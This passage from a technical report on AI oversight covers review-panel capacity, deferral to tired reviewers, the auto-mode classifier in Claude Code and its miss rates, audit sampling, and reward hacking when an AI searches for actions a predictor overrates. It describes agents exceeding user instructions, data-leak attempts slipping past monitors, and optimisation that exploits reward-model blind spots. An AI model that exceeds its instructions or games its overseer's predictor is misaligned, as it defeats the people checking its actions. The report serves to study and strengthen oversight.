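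On the videos, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The cost formula assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes.

### When flags exceed the panel's capacity

A queue can absorb a busy week, but it will keep growing if the panel regularly receives more cases than it can handle. Suppose a panel can deliberate on 500 cases a month, and the number of flags doubles from 500 to 1,000 a month. The queue grows by 500 cases a month, so after six months 3,000 cases are waiting and a new case will wait six months.

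The panel could split its 2,500 hours among all 1,000 cases. Suppose the riskiest 500 contain 300 wrong forecasts and the other 500 contain 50. Suppose also that the panel is wrong 2% of the time with five hours per case and 10% of the time with two and a half hours.

| What the panel does | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Spends five hours on each of the riskiest 500, while the AI acts on its forecasts for the rest | 60 |
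| Spends two and a half hours on each of the 1,000 | 100 |
| Quickly approves every forecast | 350 |

Human reviewers do better to deliberate properly on half the cases than to hurry through all of them. Hurried approval fixes nothing, but the records would still show that a human had approved every action.

Each of the 500 cases left over has a 10% chance of error, which is above the 8% break-even point. Acting on one costs 50 units on average, while asking about it would cost 40. The operator should therefore pay for more panel time if possible, and have the AI take a safe default on these cases until then.

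The panel's queue should not simply follow the confidence score. A better ranking is the harm that an hour of deliberation is expected to prevent:

priority = harm × (chance the forecast is wrong − chance the panel is wrong) / hours needed

With a panel that errs 2% of the time, three cases might compare as follows:

| Case | Harm of an error | Chance the forecast is wrong | Hours needed | Priority |
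|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a routine notice | 50 | 40% | 5 | 3.8 |
| Refund to a large customer | 500 | 20% | 5 | 18 |
| Change to a hospital's drug orders | 30,000 | 5% | 20 | 45 |

Ranking by confidence would reverse this order. A case should also move up if its default will soon become harmful, or if the verdict would settle many similar cases.

An operator can keep the workload steady by flagging a fixed share of each batch, such as the least confident 5%. A fixed threshold lets the system handle cases one at a time, but as Chatterjee and colleagues point out, the number it flags can change. If twice as many cases as usual fall below the threshold, this may warn the operator that the AI is receiving a new kind of case. Flagging a fixed share would instead let the AI act on half of those low-confidence cases without human review. The operator should review a sample of the extra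 cases before loosening the threshold.

### Tired reviewers

People also become less accurate as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free scans early in the morning, but 71.7% by late morning.

Mou and colleagues adapt learning to defer so that it uses the reviewer's current chance of being right. A neural network estimates that chance from the reviewer's recent results, which the system sees only for cases it sent to that person. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time when fresh and 80% when tired. If only accuracy matters, the system should send the reviewer a case it forecasts with 88% confidence when the reviewer is fresh, but not when the reviewer is tired.

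Each question can also make a reviewer's later answers worse. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers who improve as they warm up, then get worse as they handle more cases. Their system learns by trial and error when to send a case to the reviewer, with a limit on the share it can send. At the same coverage, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance.

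Both papers tested their systems on simulated reviewers, and their systems can only send a case immediately to either the model or the human. If the model is unsure and the reviewer is tired, an operator can often do better by waiting until the next day.

### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need to know what the AI proposes to do, what it would affect and what will happen if they don't answer. It is less clear whether they should see the AI's forecast.

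A forecast can help a weak reviewer. Across all the Slovenian cases in the study by Chatterjee and colleagues, Gemma alone scored 10.7 points below the first classifier, but it scored 0.4 points above the classifier when given the classifier's output. Gemma was the weaker judge, so it often did better by agreeing with the classifier. A panel whose own judgment is the standard has less reason to defer to a forecast.

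Reviewers who see the AI's forecast before they decide may anchor on it, meaning their answers move towards it. Vote counts swayed people similarly in the Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues. Anchoring would also distort the operator's records. If 40 of 100 flagged forecasts are wrong and reviewers who see them let half of these errors stand, the operator will record an error rate of 20% instead of 40%. Any threshold set using those verdicts will be too loose.

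To reduce anchoring, each panel member can record a verdict before seeing the forecast, then read the forecast and its reasons and revise the verdict if the reasons are convincing. The operator can measure anchoring by showing the forecast at the start in a random half of cases and comparing how often the panel overturns it in each half.

The AI's arguments could also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic considered this problem when designing auto mode for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a user's behalf. In auto mode, a language-model classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. In tests, adding the explanations and the outputs of the agent's tools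 made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Human reviewers might similarly benefit from seeing the original request and the proposed action before reading the AI's case for it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic observed that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the following process:

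1. A fast filter, set to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer.
2. If the filter flags the action, the classifier reasons about it before deciding.
3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version, which used the model Sonnet 4.6:

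| Test | Fast filter alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

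Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

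Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Requiring testers to approve each command as well would have raised the total to 943, so an inattentive human check would have added almost nothing.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, it found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also relies on a language model's grading of the harm.

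Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes users with similar rules. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Rules like these send cases to people based on the action itself, so they still work when the classifier is confident and wrong.

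### Approval clicks as a target

By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. A predictor trained on those clicks could be 97% accurate by always predicting approval, and it would never block anything. A high approval rate can be reasonable, since most requests are harmless. But the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and a predictor trained on such clicks would learn to approve them too.

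Auto mode's classifier applies written rules about which actions are dangerous and what the user has authorised, rather than predicting what the user would click. This is closer to what users would decide if they read each command and understood its effects, but someone still has to check whether the rules match those decisions. An operator could take a random sample of actions, give users enough time and information to judge each one, and compare their verdicts with the classifier's.

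How the system asks may also affect how much people think. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that they considered the plans more carefully, but it suggests that a few questions about the overall approach may draw more useful answers than hundreds about single commands. The classifier would still have to check individual actions, because a safe plan can include a dangerous step.

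Anthropic's 52 real cases are closer to considered verdicts than ordinary clicks are, because an employee refused each action or someone flagged it afterwards. But the set contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often the classifier approves dangerous actions that go unnoticed.

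## Finding errors that were never flagged

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes they see. Operators therefore need to know how many errors go unreviewed because the predictor was confident, and whether those errors are the most harmful.

### How many errors carry high confidence

JEV is the cheap judge that passes its uncertain cases to GPT-6. Li and colleagues counted how often each model was wrong while reporting a confidence of 0.9 or more, on RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench.

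| Measure | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: share of errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 21% | 41% |
| RewardBench: error rate among verdicts at that confidence | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| JudgeBench: share of errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 12% | 25% |
| JudgeBench: error rate among verdicts at that confidence | 6.5% | 2.0% |

An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 53% of its RewardBench errors and 68% of its JudgeBench errors at this level of confidence.

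A judge is not safer just because a smaller share of its errors are confident. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors, and 9 of them (12%) were among its 138 confident verdicts. GPT-6 made 24 errors, and about 6 of them (25%) were among its roughly 300 confident verdicts. Although a larger share of GPT-6's errors were confident, an operator who accepted its confident verdicts and escalated the rest would have been wrong less often and escalated far fewer cases than one who did the same with JEV.

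In the main test, JEV judged each pair in both orders and escalated it if the average confidence was below 0.9. The escalated pairs made up 31.5% of the total and contained 85% of JEV's errors. That left about 22 errors among roughly 1,100 accepted pairs, a selective risk of 2%. On RewardBench, escalating a quarter of the pairs caught 82% of the errors. On JudgeBench, catching 90% of the errors required escalating 65% of the pairs, and escalating that many at random would have caught about 65%.

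On pairs where the worse answer is more elaborately written, the AUROC of JEV's confidence drops to 0.76, and more errors go unflagged. At a confidence of 0.9 or more, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of these misleading pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate. Most of the confident errors on misleading pairs were made at a confidence below 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it would have escalated 76% of the pairs. A polished description of a bad plan might similarly mislead an AI that is predicting its overseer's verdict.

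### What the threshold tests measured

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with about 100 labelled cases from the workload where the system will run. They look for the loosest threshold at which the combined system loses at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. To allow for the small sample, they require

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average difference in accuracy between the combined system and GPT-6, s is the standard deviation of that difference across cases, and n is the number of cases.

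In repeated simulations, thresholds chosen from the average difference alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of runs. With the formula, which allows for sampling error, this happened in about 5% of runs. Using the average alone also failed in a test with GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge. It gave a threshold of 0.7 based on 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench, and the system then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

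Li and colleagues also ran the recommended procedure live on 570 new pairs, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The formula gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 for the two workloads. The system escalated 74% of the pairs, which contained 93% of JEV's errors, and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. The cautious rule kept accuracy up despite the weak predictor by accepting few cases.

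In all these tests the system escalated to a stronger model, never to a person, and the threshold rule compares the system only with that model. If JEV and GPT-6 make the same mistake, the difference in accuracy on that case is zero, so the mistake does not make the threshold stricter. An operator who escalates to a panel would need to compare the accepted forecasts with considered verdicts instead.

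### Errors that models share

A second model can find errors in the accepted cases only if it is right where the first model is wrong. JEV gave its maximum confidence on 2,332 of the 4,850 items in the three main benchmarks, and about 2% of those answers contradicted the label. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items, so GPT-6 would have caught at most two of JEV's errors among them.

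Some of these shared errors were probably mistakes in the labels. When a person checked 26 answers on which both models had contradicted the HaluEval benchmark, the evidence did not support the label in 24 cases.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied shared errors by comparing JEV with three inexpensive language models on sets of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had rated. From each of seven sets, they took the 12 wrong ratings in which JEV was most confident. The three language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, after allowing for how often each judge gives that rating in general.

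More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. Taking the median of the judges' ratings never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge. The pattern also appeared with Perplexity's Decider, a second product of JEV's type, although the other judges repeated fewer of its confident errors (86.5%, against 47.9% expected).

In the sets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with one another. Many of these errors may be defensible ratings that differed from the average, which is an important weakness in this evidence.

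Shared errors limit cross-checking. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 accepted forecasts are wrong, and a second model agrees with 98% of the correct ones.

| Share of errors the second model repeats | Disagreements | Errors among them | Error rate where both models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 248 | 50 | 0.51% |
| 96% | 202 | 4 | 0.98% |

In the second row, agreement between the models barely lowers the chance of error from the original 1%. A panel that reviewed all 202 disagreements would find four errors, while 202 cases chosen at random would contain about two.

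Cross-checking can still work when a stronger model can derive the right answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But on one set of essays, people gave 36% of ratings in the top two levels, while JEV and the three language models each gave at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which no judge could have worked out from the text. An overseer's verdicts may also depend on conventions that nobody has told the predictor about.

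Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested what happens when a model lacks this kind of information. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that is given only the reporting clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list.

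Another test used questions about invented businesses that use ordinary words in special ways. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong when it wasn't given the definitions. When asked each of these questions ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer every time on 93, and its majority answer was still wrong on 142. For the redefined words, agreement among the answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56 and stated confidence with 0.46, so neither was much use. DeepSeek also made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 made, compared with 29% expected by chance.

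Supplying the definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%, but asking it to write its own definitions first raised accuracy only to 71%. A short definition based on the source also made JEV's confidence more informative, raising its AUROC on questions about real contracts from 0.64 to 0.87. The contract results are less reliable than those for the invented businesses, because language models drafted the answer keys and, of the 20 contract keys that two models checked, both supported only 13.

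An operator may gain more by giving the predictor the overseer's definitions and past decisions than by asking a second model that also lacks them. Checks of accepted cases should use information that the predictor didn't have.

### When abstention helps some groups less

Confident errors can also concentrate in particular groups of cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets where a misleading feature usually accompanied the right answer. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often had a chest tube to treat it. A model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may not have been treated, so a missed diagnosis matters most for them.

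Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the worst group benefited less than the others. Cutting coverage from 100% to 50% on a set of sentence pairs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifiers abstained more.

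Flagging unsure cases can lower accuracy among the accepted ones when a group's errors are mostly confident. Suppose a predictor handles 100 unusual requests that look routine. It is confident about 60 and wrong on 36 of those, and it is unsure about the other 40 and wrong on 14 of those. If the system accepts all 100, the error rate is 50%. If it flags the 40 unsure cases, the error rate among the accepted ones rises to 60%. The number of unflagged errors still falls from 50 to 36, so flagging helps this group if the panel decides the flagged cases well.

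*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in three models that match images with text. One dataset, Waterbirds, combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water. When the confidence score was the gap between the top two classes and the threshold was meant to accept 80% of images, the models accepted the least-accepted group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than the average. In most of the Waterbirds tests, the worst group also had more errors than it would have had if abstention had treated all groups alike. The study found no clear excess of this kind on NICO++, a dataset of everyday categories photographed in different settings.

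Changing the confidence score did not solve the problem. When Sahoo and colleagues used only the top class's score, the difference in acceptance on Waterbirds fell to 4 to 6 points, but the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. An operator would have to compare confidence scores on the overseer's own cases.

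Limiting each group's error rate can create another inequality. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* warns that a group with a high underlying error rate will get fewer answers under the same limit. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that abstention can widen existing disparities when the model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. If a panel decides the flagged cases, people in these groups may get more careful decisions but wait longer for them. An operator should therefore track each group's coverage and waiting times as well as its errors.

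Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all groups. But this training requires someone to label the groups in advance, so it can't be used for a blind spot that nobody has identified.

### Why the returned verdicts mislead

A panel that reviews only flagged cases learns nothing directly about the accepted ones. This is a form of selection bias, because the predictor's confidence determines which verdicts the operator sees. Retraining on those verdicts mainly improves the predictor on cases it already found difficult. If the predictor is confidently wrong about requests that involve a complaint, for example, the error could persist through many rounds of retraining.

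*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes the problem of unflagged errors by contrasting credit card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech on web pages. If a screening system passes a hateful page as harmless, its operator may never find out.

Complaints from users are a biased sample too. A person may complain if a calendar assistant wrongly refuses their request, but a colleague may never know that the assistant wrongly granted access to their calendar. An operator who counted complaints would see mostly wrongful refusals and might loosen the rules.

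Selecting cases by disagreement between models leaves a similar gap. In the JEV study, humans checked the 163 labels that JEV or GPT-6 had disputed, plus 20 others as controls. If both models and the label were wrong about an item, only the controls could reveal the error. Even if all 20 controls had correct labels, the error rate among the remaining items could be as high as 14%.

### Random audits and how to weight them

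The panel can find unflagged errors by deliberating on a random sample of accepted cases. The coin in Christiano's scheme would supply such a sample if the operator made heads more likely. Reviewers should receive these cases mixed in with flagged ones and unlabeled, because they may otherwise assume that an accepted forecast is probably right.

Suppose the system in the earlier example flags 500 of its 10,000 monthly cases, and the panel overturns 40 of the flagged forecasts. To estimate how many errors went unflagged, the operator has the panel audit 200 of the 9,500 accepted cases, and the panel finds 8 errors.

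| Cases | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 200 | 8 | 47.5 | 380 |

Each audited case represents 9,500/200 = 47.5 accepted cases, so the 8 errors found in the audit represent about 380. Adding the 40 errors found among flagged cases gives an estimated total of 420, an error rate of 4.2%. Pooling the 700 reviews would overstate the rate at 48/700, or 6.9%, because flagged cases are heavily overrepresented.

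In general, the estimate is

total errors ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ,

where the sum covers every error the panel finds and πᵢ is the chance that the panel would review case i. The formula works only if every case has some chance of review. If the operator never audits forecasts with more than 99% confidence, no weighting can recover the errors among them.

The estimate is rough because the audit found only 8 errors. A 95% confidence interval for the number of unflagged errors runs from about 165 to 735. But even at the low end, only about a fifth of all errors were flagged (40 out of 205), so the operator can conclude that the scores are poor. If the audit had found no errors, the operator could have been 95% confident that there were at most about 140 unflagged errors.

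Audits take up panel time that could go to flagged cases. If the panel spends 60 of its 500 monthly reviews on audits and finds no errors, it can conclude only that the error rate among accepted cases is probably below 4.9%. After a year, 720 audits without an error would lower that limit to 0.42%, provided the predictor and the mix of cases had stayed the same.

### Counting harm as well as errors

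Counting every error equally can obscure the most serious ones. Suppose 99 unflagged errors concern the wording of routine notices and do 50 units of harm each, and one error in a hospital's drug orders does 30,000. The drug error accounts for 86% of the total harm. The JEV studies did not measure harm, so their figures don't show whether confident errors are more or less serious than the ones the system escalates.

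An operator can measure harm by auditing high-stakes cases more often. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible with a fixed number of audits, a standard rule from survey sampling is to divide the audits in proportion to

number of cases × harm of an error × √(error rate × (1 − error rate)).

Suppose 9,000 accepted cases are routine and 500 are high-stakes. An error does 50 units of harm in a routine case and 3,000 in a high-stakes one, and both groups have about the same error rate. Of 200 audits, about 46 should then go to routine cases and 154 to high-stakes ones. A simple random sample would include only about 11 high-stakes cases. The weights also change, with each routine audit representing about 196 cases and each high-stakes audit about 3.

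### Finding a rare type of error

Random audits are slow at finding rare mistakes. If one type of error affects 1 in 1,000 accepted cases, about 3,000 audits are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the same number needed to certify an error rate of 0.1%.

The error is much easier to find if it occurs only in a recognisable group of cases. If the group makes up 2% of accepted cases, the error affects 0.1%/2% = 5% of the group. The chance of missing it in 59 audits of the group is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 audits are enough, and they take 295 hours. The same 59 audits spread over all accepted cases would have less than a 6% chance of finding the error.

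If nobody knows which 2% to look at, this advantage disappears. The operator could divide the accepted cases into 50 groups of equal size and audit 59 in each, but that takes 2,950 audits, almost as many as random sampling. But if staff can name five suspicious groups and the right one is among them, 295 audits are enough.

Finding one error also makes similar errors easier to find. An auditor choosing cases at random would need to check about 1,000 on average to find the first. Once someone recognises what it has in common with similar cases, about one in 20 cases audited from that group will contain another.

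Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated this kind of search. They call a confident error an "unknown unknown", as opposed to a "known unknown", where the model is wrong but unsure. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the cases on which the model is confident, and group those with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Have a person check one case from each group.
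3. Choose the group that looks most promising, based on how many errors it has produced so far, the cost of checking and how uncertain that estimate still is.
4. Check a random case from that group, update the estimate and choose again.

In one experiment, an image classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours confidently classified white and brown dogs as cats. The search for these errors kept returning to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, where it found many, and rarely checked white cats. The search found errors more efficiently than checking cases at random or checking the least confident ones.

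The experiments suited the method because the researchers created most of the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data and could check 20% of the confident cases. A panel has far less time, and its errors may be more thinly spread. In the example with 50 groups, checking one case from each would have only a 5% chance of revealing the error. Lakkaraju and colleagues also say that if the available features don't distinguish the errors from other cases, no learning method can do better than a blind search.

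### Searching for failures on purpose

People can also try to make the predictor fail. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find web pages that their classifiers would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error. The usual method, which checked equal numbers of pages from each level of confidence, found errors in 9%. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%.

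A quarter of the errors that workers found were cases where the classifier was 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless. Many of the errors seemed to form coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely. In contrast, most of the errors that the usual method found were near misses.

The rewards needed several revisions. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly blocked, since these were easier to find than hateful pages it had let through. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues eventually ran separate tasks for the two kinds of error. An overseer's staff could run a similar contest by writing requests that they expect the predictor to approve and the panel to reject. The panel would then decide who was right.

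Language models can now do part of this search. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a model read 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and suggest features that might influence decisions. For each feature, the system wrote pairs of applications that differed only in that feature and tested whether the decisions of the model under test shifted in one direction. After correcting for the number of features tested, it kept those that shifted decisions but that the model rarely gave as a reason.

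The search covered seven models from 2025, in hiring, lending and university admissions. It confirmed known biases, such as those involving gender and race, and found new ones involving Spanish fluency and formal writing, among others. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed, so someone reading its explanations would usually have missed the effect.

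Because the search does not need a human verdict on each application, Arcuschin and colleagues could test up to 2,500 applications per feature. The panel still has to decide whether the feature should matter, since a shift in decisions is not necessarily an error. If the panel decides that religion is irrelevant to a loan, at least one decision is wrong whenever the two versions of an application get different decisions. A language model that suggests features may share the predictor's blind spots, so it makes sense to ask people with different experience for suggestions too.

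Operators can't use a contest or an automated search to estimate how common errors are. The 27% success rate in the hate speech contest reflects the workers' skill, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary pages was much lower. The audit formula can't validly weight the cases a search finds, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find each one. When a search reveals a new type of failure, the operator can put cases of that kind in a separate group, audit a random sample to measure the error rate, and send the whole group to the panel until the predictor improves.

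## When the AI searches for actions the predictor will approve

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find cases that fooled their classifiers. An AI that considers many possible actions and takes the one with the highest forecast carries out a similar search without anyone asking it to. Christiano's agent Arthur chooses actions this way. If the predictor overrates a few actions, Arthur will tend to pick them, so a predictor that is reliable on ordinary cases can fail once the AI uses its forecasts to choose actions.

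### Picking the highest forecast

Suppose the predictor wrongly gives 1% of possible actions the top score, with full confidence. An AI that picks one action at random would take one of these overrated actions 1% of the time. If it instead draws 100 actions at random and takes the one with the highest score, it would take an overrated action about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming any overrated action in the draw outscores the others.

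If a flag catches nine in ten of the overrated actions and the AI discards every flagged action, only 0.1% of actions are both overrated and unflagged. But the top-rated of 100 actions is one of them 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of the time, about 95 times the base rate. To bring this chance down to 0.1%, the flag could miss only one overrated action in 1,000.

The next table varies the number of actions the AI considers. Its last column assumes that an overrated action deserves a rating of 0, that the other actions deserve ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the predictor ranks those other actions correctly.

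| Actions considered | Overrated action chosen, no flag | Overrated action chosen, with flag | Average true rating, with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 26% | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.37 |

Searching helps at first, because the AI finds better ordinary actions. With 1,000 candidates it does worse than it would by acting at random.

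A standard calibration test would barely detect the problem. If all the other forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error without the flag would be only 0.01, because overrated actions are 1% of cases. But the search then moves most of the AI's decisions to the one confidence level where the forecasts are wrong.

Many small errors have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Suppose 100 actions all deserve a rating of 0.5, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest forecast will average about 0.75, so a rule that flags forecasts below 0.7 will usually let that action through.

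### Reward models and ensembles

Most experiments on this problem use reward models, which learn to predict human approval from people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model can pick the best of N responses from a language model, or supply the score that the language model learns to raise through reinforcement learning. When the score keeps rising while real quality falls, researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking.

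*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to predict its choices. As the search for outputs that a small model scored highly intensified, the large model's scores for those outputs rose and then fell.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces this pattern in an exact calculation with five possible outputs. The average true reward is 0.31 for a single draw. As the number of draws grows, it rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the selected output is increasingly often a bad one with a 0.5% chance of appearing in any one draw.

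An early remedy was to use several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five from different random starting points and compared these ways of combining their scores:

- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five models rate a risky action 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all rate a safe action 0.7. The risky action has the higher average, 0.74, but its ratings have a variance of 0.102. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers its score to 0.69, so the safe action wins. The safe action also wins if actions are ranked by their lowest rating, 0.7 against 0.1.

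Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the training labels wrong on purpose, to imitate human disagreement, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. Averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for variance did not. With reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

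Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* after training on real human preferences. Ensembles still helped, especially when each member was pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from general text). On a summarization task, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for those chosen by a single reward model.

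But the ensemble's members shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. About 8% of the answers in one training dataset were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses but can all make the same mistake far from their training data, which is where the search leads.

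### Newer uncertainty penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the rules Coste and colleagues compared are versions of one formula:

adjusted reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a possible value of the reward and a smaller β means more caution. For the risky action above, the adjusted reward is close to the average of 0.74 when β is very large, 0.68 when β is 1, 0.41 when β is 0.2, and close to the lowest score of 0.1 when β is near zero. The variance penalty is an approximation that is exact when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Whatever the value of β, the penalty is useful only if the estimated uncertainty is realistic. If all five models rate a bad action 0.9, the adjusted reward is 0.9.

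Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its error is larger on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the best number of candidates, then with 512.

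| Task | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The researchers trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, where it removed most of the decline. On the other tasks, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical response. This works when typical responses are more often correct, but an overseer may prefer an unusual action or reject a familiar one because of a single detail. The language model also had only 3 billion parameters.

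Other work has tested uncertainty estimates only on fixed data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to put an interval around each reward, and give responses with wide intervals less weight in training. Their intervals identified the more accurate predictions better than earlier methods did. But the coverage guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, and they acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the intervals unreliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts unflagged errors, where a reward model is wrong even though its intervals for the two responses don't overlap. No method it compared was best across datasets and model sizes, and it tested none of them under search.

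### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

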